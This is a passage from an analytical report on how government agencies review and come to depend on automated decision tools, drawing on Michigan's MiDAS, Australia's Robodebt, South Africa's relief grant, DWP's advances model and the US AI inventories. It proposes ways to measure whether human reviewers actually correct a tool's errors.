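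Override rates can also vary from week to week. In the St. Louis homelessness records, Pokharel and colleagues found that after a week in which more people than usual had left transitional housing, caseworkers had about 19% lower odds of denying a place there to a household that the reconstructed rule would have given one. Caseworkers also departed from the rule more often on Mondays. A difference in override rates between a busy month and a quiet one might therefore reflect the number of free beds.

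Officials also learn from the outcomes they see, which are a skewed sample. A bail judge may well hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but never about a detained one who would have behaved. In Douglas County, both decisions that changed moved towards an investigation. Staff who hear mainly about one kind of error have good reason to guard against it, and their overrides may increasingly favour avoiding it without anybody deciding that they should.

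### Too much reliance or too little

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on risk tools. The tools have had modest effects at most, judges override them often, and in Virginia their influence seems to have shrunk. They think this should ease lawyers' fears about automation bias. Their conclusion is well supported for American criminal courts, and it usefully corrects the assumption that people always defer to computers.

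It goes too far as a general reassurance. The review notes that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. Eiermann and colleagues also observe that judges have better pay and far more status than most public servants, and a judge who overrules a tool usually answers to nobody at the court. A temporary benefits worker with a target to meet is in a very different position.

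Officials can override a tool often and still rely on it too much. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Defendants just above and below that score were not very different, so the recommendation must have swayed some decisions. Yet the same judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, mostly with bad results. They relied on the tool too little on average, but may still have relied on it too much when it was wrong. Laboratory studies are better than most court records at detecting this over-reliance because they directly measure how people respond to wrong advice.

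A tool that staff largely ignore has limited immediate danger and limited benefit. This can change quickly, because the agency decides how hard it is to override the tool. Douglas County could have made its high scores "mandatory", as Allegheny did, without changing the software. Its caseworkers would then have had to justify to a supervisor the decisions they had been making in a 12-minute conversation.

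## How an agency comes to depend on a tool

An agency can come to depend on a tool through a series of small decisions about staffing and workload, as well as through a single decision to make its score mandatory. In the usual account, the tool first saves staff time. Managers then raise caseload targets, and the agency leaves posts empty or drops a manual check. With more cases to handle, staff open the source records less often and lose some of their skill at judging a case unaided, until the agency can no longer work without the tool.

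Nobody seems to have followed one agency through this whole sequence, so the evidence for it comes from different places. The best-documented failures, in Michigan and Australia, were also more abrupt. Both governments removed human checks near the start, expecting to save money.

### The evidence for each step

Tools often save time. Canada's pay assistant cut the time staff spent on one type of case by 22%. In the UK, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next action in immigration enforcement cases. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that the aim was to let staff spend their time on casework instead of searching for the next record to consider.

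A tool can also create work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into the algorithms. When the tools disrupted the agency's procedures, the caseworkers also had to repair the damage, without extra time to do so. An agency that has already budgeted for the expected savings may cut posts anyway.

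There is little direct evidence that managers respond to saved time by raising caseload targets. The EDPS mentions volume targets in its account of Robodebt, but does not compare them with earlier ones. The claim that managers raise targets is mostly an inference from why agencies buy tools. Saxena and Guha note that American child welfare agencies turn to algorithms because they have limited resources, heavy workloads and high staff turnover. An agency like this will probably use the saved time for more cases, and if it has a long backlog, that may be the right choice.

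The removal of staff and checks is much better documented. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), the state designed its $52 million fraud system to save money by removing human review from unemployment claims. In a milder example, HMRC postponed its payroll check because temporary staff could not manage it.

In casework, the idea that the remaining staff open the source record less often is largely an inference. It is a reasonable one, because people in experiments make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to the many requests they approve. An agency could check its access logs to see whether its own staff open the source record less often.

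The final step, when working without the tool becomes impractical, can last for years. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped its system from deciding fraud cases alone in August 2015 but kept using it to process claims. The agency did not announce a $78 million replacement until November 2022, according to its *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023). In a response to auditors the following year, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) still said that an aging system and dependence on a vendor had affected its ability to make necessary changes. An agency can depend on a supplier in this way even if it has kept all its investigators.

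### Conditions that turn review into approval

A higher caseload target can lower the correction rate even if nobody trusts the tool more. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency has seven hours a day for flagged claims. Reading a file properly takes five minutes, and confirming a flag without reading the file takes one. As in the careful office, caseworkers notice 70% of the errors in the files they read and act on 90% of those they notice.

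| Daily target per caseworker | Caseworkers needed for 400 flags a day | Files they have time to read | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 flags | 5 | 100% | 63% |
| 140 flags | 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 210 flags | 2 | 25% | 16% |

Every row has the same written procedure, in which a caseworker confirms or clears each flag. The agency saves three salaries, and the correction rate falls by three-quarters. The rate would fall more slowly if caseworkers could tell which files most needed reading.

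Even caseworkers with enough time need authority to override the tool, and one Douglas County team doubted it had that authority. They also need evidence from outside the tool's data, such as HMRC's payroll records.

Fear of blame can also lead caseworkers to approve a tool's flags, as Albright's results from bail courts suggest. A caseworker who dismisses a correct flag has made that decision alone, and an auditor can trace it to them. There is little direct evidence of this effect from benefits offices.

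Some agencies add to the imbalance by requiring reasons only from officials who reject the tool's output, as Allegheny County did for its "mandatory" label. If writing the reasons takes four minutes, a caseworker who reads a file and clears the flag spends nine minutes on it, while one who confirms the flag without reading the file spends one minute.

Critics say IPIC has the same imbalance, with officials having to explain a rejected recommendation but not an accepted one. The Home Office has confirmed that the tool applies rules to a pool of records and recommends an action to consider. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenged IPIC and a second tool before the ICO in August 2025. Computer Weekly reports the campaign group's claim that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little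 scrutiny. These criticisms are one side's case in a dispute, and the ICO does not appear to have announced an outcome. The claim about nudges is plausible, but showing how the design affects officials' decisions would require figures on how often they accept right and wrong recommendations.

There is a good argument for requiring officials to give reasons for overrides. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions when they overrode the tool, and having to write down a reason may make an official question a prejudice. An agency can keep that benefit and reduce the imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

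### Michigan's fraud findings with and without an investigator

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) offers a comparison between fraud findings made by a computer alone and those that also involved staff. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases from as far back as 2007. The state later re-examined every unappealed case from this period in which it had imposed a fraud penalty. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

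| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered that review, and a University of Michigan (2024) explainer repeats the figure. The 85% figure is the better estimate for the computer's findings because it covers many more of them.

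Investigators may not have cut the error rate in half, because the state did not assign cases to the two groups at random and the computer may have referred cases that were different from the start. The table also leaves out everyone whom an investigator cleared, because those people never received a penalty.

These two gaps leave the investigators' correction rate almost unknown. If 85 in every 100 cases they received were wrong, as among the other cases, they must have cleared at least 73 or so of those 85, about 86%, to bring the error rate among the remaining findings down to 44%. But they may have corrected nothing if only 44% of the cases referred to them were wrong to begin with.

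The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why staff missed so many errors. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that had involved staff to some degree, and had reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, it had spread the claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter.

For example, someone might earn $650 a week for six weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $3,900 for the quarter, which averages $300 a week over 13 weeks. The claimant then appears to have hidden $300 of earnings for each week on benefits. An investigator who accepts the averaging will confirm the finding, however carefully they read the file.

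Without the averaging cases, the agency would have reversed about 13% of the findings it had reviewed by then, instead of 47.5%. The 13% is only a rough guide to how well staff handled the other cases. The agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do, so some of these claimants may have been working. Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from the claimant, and 7.5% relied on information that had arrived after the original decision. A phone call or a few more weeks might have given investigators the evidence they lacked in those cases.

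The agency says that in most of the reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer could compare wage records with claims, but it could not determine from them what a claimant had intended. Intent mattered a great deal to claimants because a fraud finding carried a penalty. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and people whom the system had accused later won a $20 million settlement.

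Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings. Some of the agency's decisions were still unreliable after staff returned to this work. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of cases. That figure covers more than fraud, and people tend to appeal decisions they think are wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the staff who replaced the computer made errors.

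### What Robodebt removed

Before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients declared. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If the recipient could not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment information.

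Robodebt made recipients responsible for disproving their debts. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department treated the employer's annual figure as the main evidence of income. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the figure, the system spread it evenly across fortnights, often for the whole year. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the averaging repeated Michigan's mistake over a longer period.

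In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

The department also made it harder to find an error through a conversation with the recipient. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters and told compliance officers to send people back to the website. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that this phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". This finding goes further than the EDPS's account of staff who validated notices without reviewing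 them properly.

Under the process that Robodebt replaced, officers protected recipients by looking for better evidence before they raised a debt. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff carried out the process but still relied on the tax figure to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. A person who applies the averaging rule gets the same wrong debt as a computer. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun's summary of the commission's message, "There should have been a human in the loop", is therefore right about the old process but could mislead another agency.

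The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, publication of the business rules so that independent experts could examine them, and possibly a body to audit automated decisions. It also wanted the agency to consult frontline staff when designing programmes and respond to their feedback. It did not recommend that a person check every automated decision. The measures it proposed are better suited to finding a faulty rule than having officers check cases one at a time.

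Robodebt also shows how an agency can come to depend on a tool's savings. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. The plan relied on keeping compliance officers out of most cases. When tribunal members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt, the department corrected those people's cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The commission also found dishonesty and political pressure, so the budget only partly explains why the department continued.

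The savings never reached the promised level. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many short-term and agency staff to answer enquiries. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged tax data. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to people with almost no other support. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online and often treated the results of automated bank and database checks as final. Any deposit could count as income, including loans and money received for somebody else. The number of recipients fell from an initial 16 million to 5.6 million in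 2022, though the online-only rule probably kept some people from applying.

The High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional in January 2025, including those that authorised the automated checks. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, in the government's appeal, the groups that brought the case cited a 33% error rate in the database checks and a 99% rejection rate for applicants' appeals. If a third of the appealed refusals were wrong, a process that rejected 99% of appeals could have corrected at most about 3% of those errors.

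The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The National Treasury told the judges that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. As in Australia, the government had budgeted around the system's decisions, so correcting them is expensive.

### Whether skills fade

Bainbridge called the loss of skill an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators practise less and are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite newer studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, but much of this research concerns writing, programming and medicine.

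A 2025 study of endoscopists comes closest to testing the idea in everyday professional work. Researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards. If the cause was loss of skill, doctors who had been good at the task got worse within months. But the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could also explain some of the fall.

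The result applies only partly to casework. An endoscopist searches a moving image for growths that the AI would normally mark. A caseworker reads documents, applies rules and sometimes phones the claimant, and may keep practising most of these skills while using a fraud tool. The study also measured how doctors performed with the AI switched off, which is closer to an agency's position during an outage than to a caseworker's task of noticing that a flag is wrong.

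Agencies can lose skills faster through turnover than through forgetting. If a quarter of caseworkers leave each year, only about a third of the original staff remain four years after a tool is introduced, and everyone else learned the job with it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills they would need to take over from it. Most of the Allegheny screeners who coped well with the faulty scores had learned the job before the tool arrived, so a later group might do worse with the same fault.

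Mitchell and colleagues recommend countering this by rotating staff to protect their attention and setting up routines that preserve their knowledge of the work. The benefits agency could have each caseworker select claims by hand for a few days every quarter. This would reduce output somewhat, but it would give new staff experience they could not get from reviewing flags.

### When dependence does less harm than independence

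An agency may reasonably accept dependence on a tool that is much more accurate than its staff. Suppose caseworkers without a tool decide 100,000 claims a year and get 12% wrong. A tool gets 5% wrong, but the agency comes to rely on it so heavily that nobody can check its output or replace it. Each year the tool has a one-in-twenty chance of a fault that affects 20,000 claims and a one-in-ten chance of an outage that leaves 4,000 unhandled.

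The tool makes 5,000 ordinary mistakes a year. The fault adds an average of 1,000 and the outage 400, for a total of 6,400, compared with 12,000 for the caseworkers. If every failure does equal harm, the agency should accept the dependence. It should not if the caseworkers got only 6% of cases wrong, because they would then make 6,000 errors, fewer than the total with the tool.

Staff can be less accurate than a tool, as most of the bail judges and the unaided caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial were. Losing their skills does less harm where they add little. But to make this comparison, an agency has to know how staff perform without the tool, and it can no longer find out once nobody works that way. It also has to compare the tool with the process it replaced. Robodebt, for example, replaced a process in which officers obtained better evidence of people's income.

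Agencies can also use a tool, even uncritically, without becoming dependent on it. Polish job-centre staff almost never changed the categories the tool assigned, yet the government was able to abandon profiling in 2019. Caseworkers in Douglas County reached a provisional decision before they saw a score, so they could have carried on without one.

Saxena and Guha describe a more positive example. At the child welfare agency, a simple algorithmic tool supported caseworkers' own decisions, within an approach that takes account of families' trauma, and led to better outcomes. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using the tool properly, which a department that buys a tool to cut its staffing budget is unlikely to do.

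## Measuring review and dependence

An agency can easily collect its override rate, because the case system already records it, but can learn little from it about how well staff review a tool's output. Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations a year, 5% of them wrong, and each overrides 5%. In one office, staff override exactly the 500 wrong recommendations, so no errors remain. In the other, staff override 500 recommendations at random. On average, they correct 25 of the 500 errors and turn 475 correct recommendations into wrong decisions, which leaves 950 errors, almost twice as many as with no review.

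The override rate lumps corrections and wrong overrides together. An agency can separate them if it checks a sample of its overrides and also knows how often the tool is wrong:

correction rate = override rate × share of overrides that were right ÷ tool's error rate

This gives 100% for the accurate office and 5% for the random one. The tool's error rate is hard to measure because it includes wrong recommendations that everybody accepted, which an agency won't find if it studies only its overrides.

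Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate, since someone who never overrides a tool known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. This comparison would identify an office with no overrides, but both of these offices would pass. In *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority is more cautious and treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation.

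### Errors placed in the caseload

The most direct way to measure the correction rate is to put known errors into the queue, much as White and colleagues proposed for passport officers, and count how many of the errors staff correct. The Dutch authority calls this "mystery shopping". An agency could borrow steps from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, such as establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy, and changing one thing.

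The benefits agency could take an old claim that two experienced investigators agree never warranted an investigation, replace the identifying details, and attach a flag. It should place some correct flags in the same way, because otherwise a caseworker who cleared every flag would get a perfect score.

An agency can test whether caseworkers read a record by attaching a wrong flag to an accurate one. If it falsifies the record instead, it tests whether they check another source, and they can pass only if there is one.

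Suppose caseworkers catch 60 of 100 placed errors. The estimated correction rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Halving that margin would take 400 placed errors. Estimates for individual caseworkers are much less certain. A caseworker who caught six out of ten errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%.

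The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of errors can affect the measured correction rate more. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault passed the automated checks, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An agency could therefore greatly raise or lower its correction rate by choosing which errors to place. It would do better to copy mistakes the tool has actually made, in the same proportions. Even then, it could copy only the mistakes that somebody found, which are probably easier to spot.

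Placed errors can also make staff more alert than usual. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Although the numbers are small, the result is a reason to spread placed errors out.

A large agency can do this easily, since 100 test cases would be hard to notice among 100,000 flags and, at five minutes each, would take caseworkers about eight hours. Adding 100 test cases to the small grants office's 2,000 recommendations a year would raise the share of wrong ones from 1% to nearly 6%.

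Airport security has long used a version of this method. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. Immediate feedback helps people learn, but it also shows them what a test looks like, so an agency that mainly wants an accurate measurement should wait before telling staff which cases were tests.

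### Keeping placed errors away from claimants

The worst test design would attach false flags to real households' claims and rely on someone to reverse the damage. If caseworkers missed 40 of 100 false flags, 40 households would depend on that reversal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same danger in software, where a test becomes an incident if a failed check changes the live system. The EDPS restricts injected anomalies to occasions when they will not affect individuals or worsen operators' performance.

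The safer design uses invented or thoroughly disguised claims with no link to a payment account. The agency keeps the list of test cases outside the caseworkers' system, blocks every action on those cases, and has someone outside the team check the list daily. The block must cover letters, calls to employers and entries in fraud databases as well as payments, because a confirmed flag can trigger any of these.

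Using invented claimants makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a conscientious caseworker may try to phone one. The test team could answer the call, or give the caseworker the information that a real call would have produced.

Genuine errors need more care. If an auditor finds that a real flag is wrong, the agency should not leave it in the queue to see whether a caseworker notices, unless it has already made sure the household will be paid on time.

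The agency should also treat staff fairly. It can tell them that it runs tests without saying when, and it should not discipline anyone over a few misses that could easily be due to chance. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. It cites Polish job centres, where a trainer reportedly told staff not to correct the tool's profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

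### Blind decisions and second reviews

Placed errors test only for kinds of mistake that someone has already thought of. To find others, an agency can give a random sample of real cases to a second caseworker, who decides from the record without seeing the tool's output or the first caseworker's decision. By comparing the three answers, the agency can estimate the tool's error rate, the correction rate and the rate of wrong overrides.

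Measuring the correction rate takes a large sample. At the benefits agency, a sample of 1,000 flags would include only about 50 wrong ones, so the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The second caseworker's own mistakes can badly distort the result. If they get 5% of cases wrong, they will correctly reject about 47 of the 50 wrong flags, but they will also reject about 47 of the 950 right ones. Half of the tool's apparent errors will then be the caseworker's, and the careful office's correction rate will look like 29% instead of 57%. A third person with better evidence, such as payroll records or a call to the claimant, has to settle the disagreements before anyone calculates a rate.

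If the sample contains only flagged claims, the second caseworker is not really blind. The agency needs to include claims the tool did not flag, which would also show how many cases the tool misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does something close to this with a model it uses to look for fraud in requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment. According to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff receive both requests that the model rated high-risk and requests from a randomised control group. They do not see a risk rating or learn that the model made the referral. In 2024–25, the model was about three times as effective as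 random selection at identifying fraud risk.

The comparison also showed that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff were equally likely to refuse requests from both groups once it had referred them. The model also referred some age groups more often, even though its referrals of them were less likely to be correct. DWP decided to retrain the model.

This design measures the model better than it measures the staff. DWP treats a referral as correct if the employee refuses the payment, so a wrongful refusal counts as a success for the model. Hiding the score stops staff from deferring to it, but they may still assume that a request reached them for a reason.

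Many agencies would find it simpler to have a second official check the finished decision. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second official sees the first decision, from parallel review, in which both decide separately. Parallel review is better evidence, but high agreement proves little if both officials see the tool's output. Two caseworkers in the hurried office, who each confirm nearly 99% of flags, would agree about 97.5% of the time even if their overrides were unrelated. Both would also repeat an error built into the rules, as Michigan's investigators did when they accepted averaged wages.

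The EDPS gives auditing 10% of decision logs as an example. At the benefits agency, that would be 10,000 decisions, including about 500 wrong flags. If auditors decided all 10,000 cases again, the agency would know its correction rate to within about four percentage points. This would take about 830 hours. A 10% sample at the grants office would contain two wrong recommendations. An agency should therefore choose its sample size by how many wrong outputs it needs to see. If it samples risky cases more heavily, as the EDPS recommends, it must also give them less weight when it calculates the average.

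### Time, documents, reasons and appeals

Case systems can record how long an official spent on a decision and which documents they opened. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone on repairs. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they dealt with the fault (62% against 43%). Typing speed, cursor movement and heart rate did not distinguish the two outcomes. A manager who judged caseworkers by their clicks might therefore mistake careful reading for inactivity.

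A faster review can be as accurate as a slower one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Logs are most useful for estimating the maximum share of errors that caseworkers could correct. If caseworkers can tell that a flag is wrong only by reading the file, and they open 20% of files, they cannot correct more than about 20% of errors unless they can tell which files to open. The agency can also time competent staff on test cases and count how many real decisions took less than the shortest time those staff needed. Both measures become less useful once staff know about them, because staff can open a file and leave it on the screen without reading it.

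Asking staff is a worse way to measure review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault.

Software can measure how much an official's written reasons overlap with the tool's text. A careful official may use the same words as a careless one, so the agency learns more by putting one false detail into the tool's summary of a test case and checking whether the official repeats it. An official who leaves out the false detail may still have copied the tool's conclusion.

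Appeals provide evidence from outside the office, but that evidence depends on who appeals. Suppose 10% of wrongly suspended households appeal in the careful office and 4% in the hurried one, perhaps because the hurried office's letters explain less. If 80% of these appeals succeed, the careful office would lose about 173 appeals and the hurried office about 150, although the hurried office made more than twice as many wrongful suspensions. Claimants also have no reason to appeal when a caseworker wrongly clears a flag. Successful appeals are better for finding kinds of error to investigate than for estimating how common those errors are.

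### Indicators of dependence

Measures of review do not cover institutional reliance, which needs its own indicators.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions using the tool | Decisions made with its output ÷ all decisions of that kind | A tool can be everywhere and still be easy to drop |
| Share decided without the record | Tool-assisted decisions where nobody opened the source record ÷ all tool-assisted decisions | Opening a record is not reading it |
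| Performance without the tool | Cases completed and errors made in a planned period without it, compared with normal | Managers may choose a quiet week |
| Unaided capacity | Staff who recently passed a test without the tool ÷ staff needed for a minimum service | A short test does not show who can keep up the pace |
| Restoration time | Working days from switching the tool off until manual work reaches the minimum service | A written plan gives only a guess, so it takes a drill |

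The share of decisions using the tool is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative, as Poland's abandoned profiling tool shows. Restoration time is much more relevant to an outage. If the benefits agency's manual team starts at 60 claims a day and takes until the fifth day to reach its usual 300, a ten-day outage leaves 1,600 claims unselected, compared with 1,000 if the team works at its usual rate from the first day.

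Returning to face-to-face checks may be unrealistic for a large service. According to DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, all claimants previously had to verify their circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. The model and other data-driven controls allowed a more targeted approach. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. If each check took 15 minutes, doing them all in person would occupy about 210 full-time staff.

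Switching a tool off for a test can hurt people if the tool is more accurate than the staff. The agency can reduce this risk by running the tool where caseworkers can't see its output, and holding any decision where the two disagree until a second person has reviewed it. Claimants then keep most of the tool's protection, and the agency can compare caseworkers' decisions directly with the tool's. The agency still needs a full drill with the tool off to learn whether the office can handle the volume of cases.

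### What official guidance tests

In its 2025 report, the EDPS recommends regular external audits of how uncritically operators rely on a system, whether they should form their own judgment before seeing its output, and whether they have enough time and information. Its example of measuring reliance is the 95% agreement rate for Spain's VioGén. An agreement rate is the share of cases in which operators did not override the system, so it has the same problems as an override rate. The EDPS accepts that high agreement may simply reflect trust in the tool.

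The May 2026 checklist goes further. It includes several measures of results among many items about procedures:

| Item in the EDPS checklist | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Injected anomalies, with accuracy and speed recorded | How many errors of that kind operators catch |
| Periodic tests without the system | How well operators decide unaided |
| Error detection rate and effect on decision quality | Results, if the agency has verified answers to compare with |
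| Override frequency, agreement rates and reaction times | Activity, which can look the same in good and bad offices |
| Audits of sampled logs | Results if auditors decide the cases again, paperwork if they only check the entries |
| Training, competency matrix, workload quota and written authority to override | That the agency has made arrangements |

An agency can satisfy even the items about results just by measuring something. The hurried office could place 100 errors, catch six, report the figure to management and still tick the box. The lack of a pass mark is understandable, since the EDPS does not present the checklist as a formal test of compliance. But an assessor who gave credit for ticks would be rewarding agencies for measuring, regardless of the result.

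The checklist is weaker on institutional reliance. Testing operators without the system measures individual skill, but no item covers how many qualified staff the agency needs or how quickly it could restore manual work. Operators should have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system. Whether they dare to use it may depend on what happens to the queue afterwards.

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* also suggests regularly making decisions without the algorithm and mixing random cases in with those it selected, both of which would help. The Dutch authority has since produced guidelines on human intervention, announced in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

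None of this amounts to a legal standard for reviewers' performance. Levitina (2024) points out in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the GDPR holds organisations responsible for meaningful human intervention but sets no quality requirements for the people who provide it. She argues that data protection impact assessments should include a review of their performance. The UK has some need for such reviews, as the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

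### What agencies have published

No public agency appears to have published a correction rate based on errors deliberately placed in its own caseload. Michigan's review of old fraud findings came closer than most, but it left out everyone investigators had cleared. The Australian passport test measured the performance of real officers, but in a test session rather than during their normal work.

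DWP's blind comparison is the most useful routine measurement described here, but it is incomplete. DWP withholds how often it uses the model, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of decisions that depend on it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could analyse, because too few of the claimants referred as high-risk had answered its equality questions. DWP also publishes no estimate of how often staff wrongly refuse or approve a request. It could produce one by having other officials re-examine a random sample of refusals and approvals, with enough extra evidence to establish which were right.

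## Assigning a tier and changing it when practice changes

No agency appears to publish a correction rate measured in its own caseload, so outsiders mostly have to judge a tool's tier from the agency's description of how staff use it. The agency usually picks the tier too, and a low one saves it time and money. Records from California, the US federal government and New York City show that self-classification often produces doubtful results, but they contain much less evidence of why.

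### California's count of zero

A 2023 law requires California to list its state agencies' high-risk automated decision systems every year. It covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a system is not exempt because a human reviews its output. The first edition of the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2025) reports that 198 of 204 agencies replied and that none of them reported a high-risk system.

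That was hard to believe because, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out, the state used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. The corrections department and the Employment Development Department, which pays those benefits, had both replied to the survey. The second edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use. Three belong to the corrections department, two detect cheating at California State University, and one flags possible unemployment insurance fraud. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the six include systems the state had failed to report the year before.

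One of the corrections systems was omitted, and careful human review cannot be the reason, because corrections staff cannot change its automated scores. The system scores people from 1 to 5 on their risk of reoffending, using age, gender and criminal record. A score of 5 bars a person from the state's community reentry programmes. Anyone who disputes a score has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

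The unemployment tool closely resembles the hypothetical benefits agency's. It sorts claims by fraud risk and helps staff decide when to ask a claimant for more information. The Employment Development Department reports that people review all the output and that the score is one of many factors. It still listed the tool as high-risk, as the law's wording requires.

Six agencies withdrew entries from the second inventory, and most of their reasons are convincing. They had listed traffic research software that makes no findings about individuals, a cybersecurity product, and a camera system with its automated features switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation's reason is harder to assess. It said its "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" only compiles data, but the name suggests it does more, and the department's short statement has few details to check.

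The California Department of Technology also asks whether a system's output leads to an immediate decision or feeds into a more comprehensive review. It derived this question from the statute, but the definition of a high-risk system doesn't distinguish between the two. An agency could use the question to argue that a tool doesn't belong in the inventory if the agency promises a review.

### Federal tools that left the stricter class

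US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 as high-impact and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. The high-impact share differs greatly between departments. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, it is 59% of listed uses at Veterans Affairs and 36% at Justice, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported only two high-impact uses out of nearly 450.

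*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traced 272 tools that agencies had put in the stricter class in 2024, when it was called "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", to the 2025 inventories. In 2025, agencies listed 228 of them as high-impact, 16 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 28 as not high-impact. Agencies had to justify only the 16, so an agency has less to explain if it never acknowledges that a tool is presumed high-impact. They gave no reason for 18 of the 28 tools listed as not high-impact.

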